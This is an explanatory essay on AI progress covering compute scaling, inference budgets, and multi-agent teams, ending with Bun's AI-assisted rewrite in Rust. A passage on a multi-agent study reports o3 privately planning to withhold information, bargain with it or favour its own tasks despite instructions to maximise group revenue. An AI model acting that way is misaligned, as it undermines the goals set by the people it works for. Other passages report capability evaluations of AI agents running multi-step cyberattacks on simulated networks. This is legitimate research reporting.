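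A regression like this can't establish that compute caused the higher scores, because nobody assigned compute to developers at random. A company that can afford an enormous run can usually also afford better engineers and cleaner data, and it may save its best methods for its largest model. The developer term controls for advantages that stay constant, but not ones that grow with the company's budget. Controlled experiments such as Hoffmann's are better evidence of cause, because the researchers set each model's size and training length. But those experiments mostly measured the loss, and on much smaller models. Together, the two kinds of evidence make a good case that compute improves test scores, but exactly how much of the improvement comes from compute is much less certain.

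### Algorithms that need scale

Better algorithms and more compute are not always separate causes of progress. Researchers measure an algorithm by its compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a given level of performance and the new one needs 50, the gain is twofold. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), algorithms improved by a factor of about 20,000 in roughly nine years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounted for about a fifth of this improvement on a logarithmic scale.

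Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual improvements behind this total. They removed or replaced components of a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes accounted for less than a factor of two, and all of them together for less than a factor of ten. Even with published estimates for other innovations added, the combined factor was under 100.

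Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by comparing designs at different scales. Before the transformer, many language models were LSTMs, which process a text one token after another, while a transformer can process all the tokens at once during training. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. The transformer's error falls faster as compute increases, so its advantage grows. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2023 gives a gain of 352 times. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's rules give similar results for small runs but diverge for large ones, so switching from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's adds another factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes make up 88% of the total gain that the researchers could reconstruct, again on a logarithmic scale.

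That figure is a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest transformer had 29 million weights, and the researchers say a better-tuned LSTM could narrow the gap. Their results also suggest that changes to the exponent are rare. A transformer without the main improvements since 2017 had almost the same exponent as a modern one, and Mertens and colleagues found no significant change in the slope between 2022 and 2025. Ord's assumption that better algorithms don't change the exponent therefore seems wrong for the arrival of the transformer but about right for the years since.

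Other methods need scale because they solve a problem that small models don't have. Multi-query attention shrinks the working memory that a model needs for each stream of text, which helps little until models and texts are large. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tested it on models with about 50 and 110 million weights. It made training about a third less efficient in the smaller model, but only 7% less efficient in the larger. Sparse attention, which lets each token draw on only some of the earlier ones, went from about half the baseline's efficiency to 96% of it. Both methods came closer to the baseline in the larger model, but neither beat it at either size. Three methods that the paper classes as independent of compute together multiplied efficiency by 3.5 in the smaller model and by only 1.8 in the larger, which makes that label doubtful.

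If the best algorithms show their advantage only in large runs, a laboratory without much hardware may discard them. Josephson (2025) draws this conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* from the same research, which he co-wrote. He also reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that people can extrapolate from small experiments and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s, far more than an independent researcher can get. Both could be right, since a company may not need its largest cluster to spot a good idea but may still need more hardware than a university has.

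Better data also makes it harder to tell what caused the progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han, compares improvements in models since GPT-2 with improvements in training text. In 2019 a typical open collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025 open collections drew on the whole internet, and their makers trained classifiers to pick out the most useful pages. Patel and Han say that a naive reading of their result would credit data with most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also says that most "algorithmic" progress may really have been better data, and warns that relaxing some assumptions can change the estimates almost tenfold.

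### Whether larger runs still pay

Nearly all of this evidence concerns pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, thinks scale will soon stop being the main source of progress. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected a new age of research from 2026. His opinion carries weight because he helped make the case for scaling. He also has an interest in this view, since his new company has raised $3 billion and can't outspend the largest developers on hardware.

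GPT-4.5 gives his view some support. It had the highest score in Mertens's data, but it did worse than the regression predicts for a model with that much compute. This is only one model, its compute is an estimate, and a disappointing run could have many causes. Developers rarely publish how much compute or text they used, so outsiders can't easily check whether pre-training as a whole is slowing.

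Developers have also put more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. This works best when a computer can check the result, for example by running tests on a program. More training compute could therefore keep improving models even if gains from pre-training slowed. Reasoning models learn in this way to work through a problem before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to these models was equivalent to using as much as ten times the pre-training compute, though they cost more to run. Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main analysis. When they added ten of them, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, although it remained the largest factor.

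Reinforcement learning seems to have diminishing returns too. Ord points to a chart OpenAI published for o1, an early reasoning model, in which accuracy on competition mathematics rises in a straight line against training compute on a logarithmic axis. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore required multiplying the compute by roughly the same factor.

Reinforcement learning also requires tasks to practise on. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments, where AI models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He doubts that developers would need to teach skills this way if their models were close to learning as people do. If he is right, compute used for reinforcement learning will improve models mainly at work for which someone has built an environment and a way to check the answers.

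## More compute for each task

A developer can also get more from a trained model by giving it more test-time compute. On some kinds of work, a twentyfold increase in tokens lets the same model complete tasks several times as long, but on others it makes almost no difference.

### One long attempt or several short ones

In a serial attempt, the model works through the task in one continuous run. It might write a program, run it, read the error message and fix the faulty line. With little compute, the run could end before the fix. A long run eventually fills the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The control software then has the model summarise the earlier part and continue from the summary.

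In the parallel case, the model makes several separate attempts from the same starting point. They differ because it normally picks each token partly at random. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, then

**chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100). Raising that to 90% takes 230 attempts, and 99% takes 459.

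The 63% helps only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. That is easy when the attempts are programs and there is a good set of tests, but telling which of a hundred medical diagnoses is right may be as hard as making the diagnosis. Picking one of the hundred at random gives only a 1% chance of being right. Even a checker that accepts every right answer and only one wrong answer in a hundred may not be good enough. On average, a hundred attempts will produce about one right answer and one wrong answer that pass, so an accepted answer is right only about half the time.

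Independence is also a generous assumption when every attempt uses the same weights. A model could have a 1% success rate because it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the other ninety-nine. Repeating its attempts would then gain nothing. Parallel attempts also can't build on each other, so if a task needs ten hours of connected steps, a hundred six-minute attempts won't finish it. (Agents that divide a task and coordinate are a different case.)

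### AISI's budget experiments

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published several studies in 2026 that vary the budget. For one of them, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the company Irregular each tested models released up to November 2025 on private sets of cybersecurity tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, far more than testers usually do. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Runs at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60.

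*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on attacks against two simulated networks, each requiring a long chain of different steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and the operator needed no particular technical skill to get the gain. Newer models also got further with the same 10 million tokens. On the larger network, the average rose from 1.7 of 32 steps for a model from August 2024 to 9.8 for one from February 2026. On the smaller network, which imitates an industrial control system, even the newest models completed fewer than two of the seven steps on average. A later model, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, has since completed both networks.

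AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, which here means how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the best models' estimated horizon on narrow cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Across models released over the past year, the trend at the frontier was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. With a trend 60% steeper, a horizon that doubled every five months would instead double about every three.

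Cybersecurity might be unusually well suited to long attempts, because a model can usually tell whether a step worked. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five other benchmarks. Each model made ten runs at every task and could submit answers repeatedly within a run. In five of the runs, it learned after each submission whether the answer was right, and in the other five it learned only that the answer had been saved. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual budget, and the result of splitting the larger budget among ten attempts instead of using it all on one.

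| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Gain from the raised budget | Success with one attempt, then with ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 62.5%, 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 41.7%, 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 65.7%, 72.0% |
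| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 67.3%, 70.1% |
| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 50.1%, 78.4% |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because testers already use large budgets for them, so the comparison starts from a large budget. AISI reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

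The plateau was clearest on HealthBench, where all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, even though they could have used over 600 times as many. McFadyen and colleagues can't say whether the models lacked medical knowledge, the automatic grader stopped distinguishing good answers from better ones, or the set-up didn't suit the task. AISI's general explanation is that compute helps most when an agent can check its own work. A model giving medical advice can't check its answer by running a program or examining a patient.

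Yet HealthBench also shows the largest gain from ten attempts, because the last column counts a set of ten as a success if any one succeeds. A patient with ten different answers would still have to work out which to trust, so the rise from 50% to 78% is the gain if a perfect judge chose among the answers. Scores for single runs can also overstate success, because they credit a right answer even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

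Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without it. In ordinary use, nobody tells the model whether its answer is right unless the task comes with a test, so the 9-point gain is a better guide to what a user would get.

Newer models generally gained less from parallel attempts. On FrontierMath, three of them did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long one. From one generation to the next, models improved most consistently in the range of tasks they could solve and, on five of the six benchmarks in that analysis, in how reliably they solved them. The number of tokens they used per solution fell less consistently.

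### Tests at small budgets

If a model's success rate is still rising at the token limit, its score is only a lower bound on what it can do. The score underestimates the model most on long tasks. For each of 289 cyber and software tasks, AISI found the successful run by any model that used the fewest tokens. These token counts rose with the time a skilled person would need, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI calls the relationship proportional, but its round figures rise faster than that: thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's.

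AI could become powerful "unexpectedly" in the sense used here this way, through a jump that was not visible beforehand. Suppose a tester gives a model 2.5 million tokens per task, measures a horizon of two hours and reports that it can't do a day's work. A customer who allows 50 million tokens might get a day's work from it the same day. Nobody would have trained a new model or built a data centre, so outsiders would have had nothing to notice. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate might rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment.

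Testers can avoid most of this surprise by measuring success at several budgets and checking whether the curve has flattened. A single run at 50 million tokens is affordable, but a reliable estimate takes many tasks and several runs of each. AISI is also working on ways to forecast the results of large runs from small ones, which should be easier because success rises regularly with the logarithm of tokens. But a budget that was large enough for last year's models may be too small for this year's. Many older models stopped improving early because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes, and newer ones can keep going for longer. On a benchmark in which models rebuild existing software from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that its predecessors couldn't.

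### Plateaus and costs

Extra tokens don't help indefinitely. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) collected public results on four benchmarks, grouped the models by the half-year of their release, and averaged each group's ten best scores at each level of token use. In every period, the averages levelled off as token use rose. Newer models scored higher and could generally use more tokens before levelling off, but he found no consistent change in how much the extra tokens added. He did this work on a technical governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose views it does not necessarily represent.

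His data and AISI's conflict less than they seem to. He compared different models that happened to use different numbers of tokens, while AISI gave the same model more tokens. His benchmarks also consist mainly of exam-style questions, where a model may soon run out of useful things to try, and a score close to 100% has little room to rise. He left out repeated attempts. His plateaus are therefore good evidence that thinking longer about an exam question has limits, but much weaker evidence about long jobs with tools, where AISI found most models still improving at the largest budgets it tried.

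Cost is a more general limit. If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, ten more doublings require about a thousand times as many tokens, and a $10 run becomes a $10,000 run. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord warns, as he does for training, that logarithmic charts make such results look better than they are. His example is OpenAI's o3, which in late 2024 cost about $3,000 per puzzle in its most expensive setting, on puzzles that an untrained person would solve for $3. Running a model repeatedly produces similar curves, so it's impossible to tell from a straight line on such a chart whether the model is reasoning well or just trying often. Ord would be more impressed by a steeper line or a higher plateau.

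Tasks that are absurdly expensive today may become much cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens in April 2025. That December, a newer model did it with 5 million, at about a third of the cost. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 this year would cost $500 in two years. Epoch AI cautions that the decline might slow, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small, cheap models that drive it.

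### Longer tasks or more effort

A token bill can also rise because models are doing bigger jobs. To separate the two causes, Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research compares the cost of an AI system's work with what a person would charge for the same task, in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026). Suppose a model does a one-hour job for 5% of the human price, and its successor does a ten-hour job, also for 5%. The successor uses about ten times as many tokens, but its cost relative to a person is the same. If the first model instead needed 50% of the human price to do a harder one-hour job, the added ability would come from using more tokens on a job of the same length. That can't go on for long, because the AI would soon cost as much as the person.

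Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts illustrate the idea with invented data, so they are not evidence for it. But AISI found that even the successful runs that use the fewest tokens need more of them for longer tasks, which fits his account.

AISI's time horizons suggest that both things happen at once. A budget of 2.5 million tokens gave a two-hour horizon, or 1.25 million tokens per hour of human work, while a budget of 50 million gave a 14-hour horizon, or about 3.6 million per hour. Raising the budget twentyfold therefore made the horizon seven times as long and allowed nearly three times as many tokens per hour of human work. This comparison is rough because many runs stop well short of their budget limits. Even so, it seems that spending per task could rise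 a lot before such a model cost as much as a person. Fourteen hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour would cost $1,400, while the most expensive run in AISI's earlier study cost less than $60.

In a discussion below the article, Ord replied that METR's data on short tasks look even better than Greenblatt assumed, with horizons growing faster than cost. But he noted that newer models in the same data were not always cheaper than older ones for a given horizon. Greenblatt answered that the curves show what happens when someone stops an agent partway, and that an agent that knew it had a small budget might do better. Ord accepted the point. This leaves open how much of recent progress came from extra effort per task, which much of Ord's analysis depends on.

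### Ord's analysis of inference scaling

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord asks what would follow if training runs stopped growing much and developers put their extra compute into each task. He gives a rule of thumb for how far one can replace the other:

**effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training compute + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference compute**

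With an exponent of 0.7, ten times the inference compute is equivalent to about five times the training compute, and a hundred times is equivalent to about 25 times. The exponent summarises earlier research, some of it on board games, which found that 10 times the inference compute was equivalent to between 3 and 10 times the training compute. Ord (2025) replaced the formula with that range when he revised the analysis that October in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. He added that the gains often plateau after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude.

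Ruiloba Portilla's data allow a rough check of Ord's range. To reach 70% on a set of graduate-level science questions, larger models needed about 111,000 tokens, while models with a tenth of their training compute needed 1.6 million. (He calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but a ratio of 14 is just under 1.2.) At that rate, using ten times as many tokens would have about the same effect as using seven times as much training compute, which is within Ord's range. However, no single ratio can hold for every task, because on HealthBench, using hundreds of times as many tokens barely improved results.

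If each copy of a model needs a hundred times as much compute, a company with enough chips for a million copies can run only 10,000. It could also keep all million and run them at a hundredth of the speed. Amodei's copies, which work at 10 to 100 times human speed, would then work at 0.1 to 1 times human speed. Either way, on the day it finishes the model, the company gets a hundredth of the work it would otherwise get.

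Ord concludes that the company could deploy the model that thinks longer on only 1% as many tasks as an equally capable model that got its ability from training. That overstates the gap if both models run on the same chips. By his rule, the equally capable model would need 25 times the training compute, which normally means about five times as many weights and five times the compute per token. The model that thinks longer could therefore handle a twentieth as many tasks, rather than a hundredth. It would also need the extra compute only for hard tasks. An operator can use a thousand times the normal amount of compute on a difficult proof and the normal amount on a routine email, while a larger model needs more compute for both.

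The total compute used to train and run a model depends on how much people use it. Ord considers a model with 10¹² weights, trained on 10¹³ tokens, that writes 1,000 tokens per answer. Ignoring the difference in compute between a training token and an output token, running the model takes more compute than training it after 10 billion answers. In 2025, ChatGPT was sending that many messages every few days. For a service of that size, using ten times the compute per answer raises the total nearly tenfold, while using ten times the training compute raises it only about threefold, because the model has more weights to run. For a user with a single important question, increasing the compute per answer adds less to the total than increasing the training compute, since the model could write trillions of tokens before using nearly as much compute as a training run.

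Ord also expects the first human-level systems to be expensive to run. If they got their ability from training alone, they might cost far less than human workers from the start, and their owner could use the profits to rent more chips and run more copies. Heavy use of inference compute would slow this growth. With a hundred times the compute, the hour of debugging that GPT-5 did for $1 to $10 would have cost $100 to $1,000, at least as much as an engineer charged. Researchers could then study a human-level system, and governments could see it demonstrated, before it was cheap enough to transform the economy. But if costs fall five- to tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a hundredfold premium would disappear in two to three years, so the delay might be short.

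Using more compute for each task qualifies Karnofsky's argument about how many copies of a system its training hardware could run, because it narrows the gap between the compute needed to train the system and the compute needed to run each copy.

A model's weights would also matter less. A thief who steals them avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference, which in Ord's scenario is most of the cost of using the model at scale. For the same reason, open-weight models would be less useful to people without much hardware. In February 2025 Ord wrote that inference scaling would reduce the value of securing weights. By October he had changed this to "somewhat reduce", because some thieves don't need scale. Someone who wants help with one dangerous project can spend heavily on a few tasks, and inference scaling lets more models reach the necessary level of capability. A legal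 threshold based on training compute would not account for capability gained through inference.

Ordinary users with more money could get better answers from the same model. Ord notes that OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to the versions that used the most inference compute.

### Turning inference back into training

Developers might use long reasoning to train the next model, so that they don't have to pay for it on every task. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. It began with a network that suggested moves without looking ahead. A search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look ahead, and found better moves than the network did alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices, and repeated the process with the improved network.

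After 40 days and 29 million games against itself, the program had an estimated rating of 5,185 with search, while the best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network reached 3,055, about the level of a professional. Most of the program's strength still depended on search during play, but the network alone retained enough of that strength to play well with a tiny fraction of the compute per move.

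A developer could try the same with a language model by letting it reason at length and then training a successor to give the same answers straight away. If this worked, the developer would pay for the long reasoning only once, during training, and could again run many cheap copies. But many useful tasks have no test as exact as who won a game of Go. In his October revision, Ord writes that nobody had yet seen a laboratory use the method successfully on language models, and that it might work only in fields such as mathematics and programming.

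Ruiloba Portilla thinks the conditions for such a loop are now in place, since developers are training smaller models on more text and the cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year. Customers' demand for cheap answers is a simpler explanation for both trends, and he accepts that his data can't show whether any company is running the loop. If one were, its best model could improve a great deal before anyone outside could test it. Ord therefore wants companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near future.

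## Many agents working at once

Extra copies of an AI model help most when the work divides easily into separate tasks, such as answering a thousand customer enquiries. They help least when each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof. Many projects fall in between. Copies could write different chapters of a novel at the same time, but the chapters would have to follow one plot and be consistent with each other.

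When jobs are independent, output grows with the number of agents for as long as there are jobs to do. Much of what agents do today is probably work of this kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by mid-2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was making 2.6 million commits (sets of changes to a program's code) a week on the code-hosting site GitHub. Most of these presumably go to unrelated projects, so nobody has to make them fit together. But the agents all share GitHub, and its operators were struggling to add capacity fast enough.

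A single project is harder to speed up, and the gain depends on how much of the work the agents can do at the same time.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers met this problem long before language models, when they tried to speed up programs by adding processors. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that N workers can gain on a fixed job:

**speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)**

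Here s is the share of the job that has to happen in sequence. The rest, 1 − s, divides perfectly among the N workers. Suppose a software project takes one agent 100 hours, 10 of them spent settling the design at the start and joining the parts at the end. Ten agents still need those 10 hours, but they do the rest in 9, so they finish in 19 hours, a speed-up of 5.3. A hundred agents need 10.9 hours. A thousand need 10.09 hours, a speed-up of about 9.9, so the last 900 agents save 49 minutes. The project can't take less than 10 hours however many agents work on it, so the speed-up never exceeds 10.

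| Share of the job in sequence | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (independent jobs) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 100% (one chain of steps) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A thousand agents can finish a job 500 times as fast as one agent only if no more than about a thousandth of the work is sequential. Few projects are likely to have so little sequential work, except those that are collections of small jobs.

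But the law applies to a job of fixed size, and an operator with more agents may take on a bigger one. If the design and assembly still take 10 hours but the divisible work grows to 90,000 hours, a thousand agents finish in 100 hours, while one agent would take over ten years, so the speed-up is about 900. Large fleets therefore do best on projects that can grow without much more planning, such as translating an entire archive instead of one book.

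The formula also leaves out the time spent on coordination. Suppose that in the 100-hour project a coordinator spends six minutes on each agent's report. Thirty agents would need 10 hours for the sequential part, 3 for the divided work and 3 for the reports, or 16 in all. A thousand agents would need 100 hours just for the reports, and would finish later than one agent working alone. On these numbers, 30 is the best team size. The coordinator could appoint deputies, as large companies do, but information would then have to pass through more layers.

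Anthropic has run into this kind of limit in its own software work, where human code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. If writing code once took 80% of the time and review took 20%, even instant writing would make the whole process only five times as fast. To go faster, the company would have to hand some of the review to AI or do less of it.

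### One agent or a small team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with small teams on six kinds of work. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. Centralised teams had a coordinator that handed out and checked the work. Members of decentralised teams debated, and hybrid teams had both a coordinator and direct messages between members. Each team had the same total budget as the single agent. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change with the best and worst type of team.

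| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (work of a junior analyst) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

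On the finance tasks, a single agent searched news and company filings one after another and covered too little material. A centralised team assigned regulation, filings and business operations to separate agents and combined their findings, and the success rate rose to 63.1%.

The PlanCraft tasks are short chains of steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed to be a separate job. The agents used much of their budget on messages. Independent teams did worst, with a success rate of 17.0%.

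The change averaged −0.3% across all tasks and team types, so an operator who picked a team structure at random would have gained nothing on average.

Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents starts to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain while the coordination overhead remains. The evidence for the exact figure is weak, because they got it by dividing two regression coefficients, one of which they can't distinguish from zero and the other of which loses significance under their stricter tests. Their results also include exceptions in both directions. Decentralised teams gained on WorkBench, where the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and centralised teams lost on Terminal-Bench, where it succeeded only 34.4% of the time. Still, the rule fitted 15 of the 16 cases on the last two benchmarks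 they added, and it makes sense as a tendency. If it holds, teams will become less useful on today's tasks as models improve, and more useful on harder ones.

Each attempt had an average budget of only 4,800 reasoning tokens. In a team of three, each agent had about 1,600 tokens, including its messages to the others. AISI's cyber agents, by comparison, could use up to 50 million tokens. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how to divide a small, fixed amount of compute, but it can't show what a company would gain by doubling its chips and giving every added agent a full budget of its own.

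No team had more than nine agents. Teams of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while centralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. Across team types, the average number of turns grew roughly as the 1.7th power of team size, so doubling a team more than tripled its turns. If that pattern continued, ten agents would take 157 turns on a task that one agent does in seven, and organising a thousand agents this way would be impractical.

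### Agents that need each other's information

Teams of agents lose some output because of how the models behave, regardless of how the work is structured. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed almost every obstacle to cooperation and still found large losses. Ten copies of one model worked in a simulated company for 20 rounds. Each copy always had two tasks, each task needed four pieces of information, and a public directory listed who held what. Sending information cost nothing, and every agent was instructed to maximise the whole group's revenue. A simple program that requested everything it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161, OpenAI's o3-mini completed 103, and the more capable o3 completed only 34.

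To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the perfect score, so it could evidently do the work. When software made the requests and o3 had to decide whether to answer them, it reached 15%. In 39% of the private notes o3 wrote before acting, it planned to hold information back, bargain with it or put its own tasks first. Giving o3 a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information it shared nearly tripled its output. Later models may cooperate better than these ones from 2025, but copies with the same weights and instructions clearly don't always act as a unit.

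Doubling the team from 10 to 20 agents raised the total number of tasks completed for seven of the eight models. For five of those seven, tasks per agent fell by between 9% and 23%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, went from 161 tasks to 293, or from 16.1 per agent to 14.6. The other two, the weakest models, slightly more than doubled their totals. DeepSeek-R1's total didn't rise, though its results varied widely between runs.

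Yadav and colleagues report a much steeper loss when teams grow from ten agents to 20. "Pipeline efficiency", the share of ready tasks that agents actually submit, fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini. However, the figures for 20 agents use a different measure from those for ten. For all eight models, they equal the total number of tasks divided by 400, which is roughly the perfect score for a team of 20. If both team sizes are compared with their perfect scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from about 80% to 73% and o3-mini from about 51% to 47%. The larger teams were less productive per agent, but for most models productivity did not collapse.

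Newer models have trouble coordinating too. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by putting teams of each into a survival game in which agents explore, trade, build and fight. Some tasks require several agents to act at the same moment, or one agent to quickly finish what another has started. The models averaged about 6% of the maximum reward. On the hardest setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the second-highest score for ordinary tasks but earned 4.2% of the reward for coordination, compared with 17.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So a model's skill at ordinary tasks is a poor guide to how well a team of its copies will do.

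### The cost of a larger team

Frederick Brooks's book on software engineering, *The Mythical Man-Month*, popularized the idea that adding people to a project can slow it down. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) looked for a similar effect among agents in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight small web applications, such as a library system and a site for booking cinema tickets. The number of tokens per agent fell as teams grew to around eight agents, then rose.

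Wu and colleagues call eight agents the empirical optimum, but total token use kept rising as the team grew. Eight agents used more tokens than four to build the same application. Fewer tokens per agent may mean only that each agent had less to do. The test counted tokens and did not measure how quickly or how well the teams worked, so it gives no reason to prefer eight agents to two or twenty.

They attribute the rising cost to the number of pairs of agents that might need to communicate. A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for 8 agents and 496 for 32. If every agent reports to a coordinator instead, the number of links grows only in proportion to the size of the team. Wu and colleagues built a team of specialists with a coordinator and compared it with Claude Code on five applications. The team completed 85.7% of the required functions and Claude Code completed 82.0%, with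 about the same number of tokens. But the team took a third longer, so dividing the work among specialists did not save time in this case.

### Rewriting Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger project that went well. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. He thought this would take a small team of engineers a full year. With a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, he did it in 11 days, using about 50 "workflows", loops in which some agents write code and others review and correct it.

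The work divided well because Sumner prepared it first. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common pattern, and Claude wrote a guide from the discussion. Another workflow went through the whole program to decide which part of the code should be responsible for each piece of memory. After a trial on three files, he started the agents on all 1,448. Within about two minutes they were undoing each other's work, because they shared one copy of the code and used commands that affected all of it. Sumner banned those commands and later split the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own copy.

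At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the writing at about two days, after which nothing compiled and the agents spent some 12 hours fixing about 1,600 errors. They then had to get each of Bun's commands working and its tests to pass. Using more agents to write the code instantly would have cut the project only from eleven days to nine, a speed-up of 1.2 times, though more agents might also have shortened the later stages, since much of the fixing was done in parallel too. Sumner watched the output for most of the 11 days and had Claude change the workflows when something went wrong.

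The new version of Bun seems to work. The software developer Simon Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program on his computer, and concludes that the new version is running on millions of devices (Willison, 2026). The account of how it was made is less independent, since Anthropic owns Bun, employs Sumner and sells the model. Nobody repeated the project with a single agent, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from running many copies and how much from each copy's speed and skill.

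Bun was also an unusually suitable project because the old program defined almost exactly what the new one should do, and a test suite with a million checks could show where the new one fell short. Few projects start with either. If Sumner had wanted a new product, the agents would have had to agree on what to build before they could divide the work.

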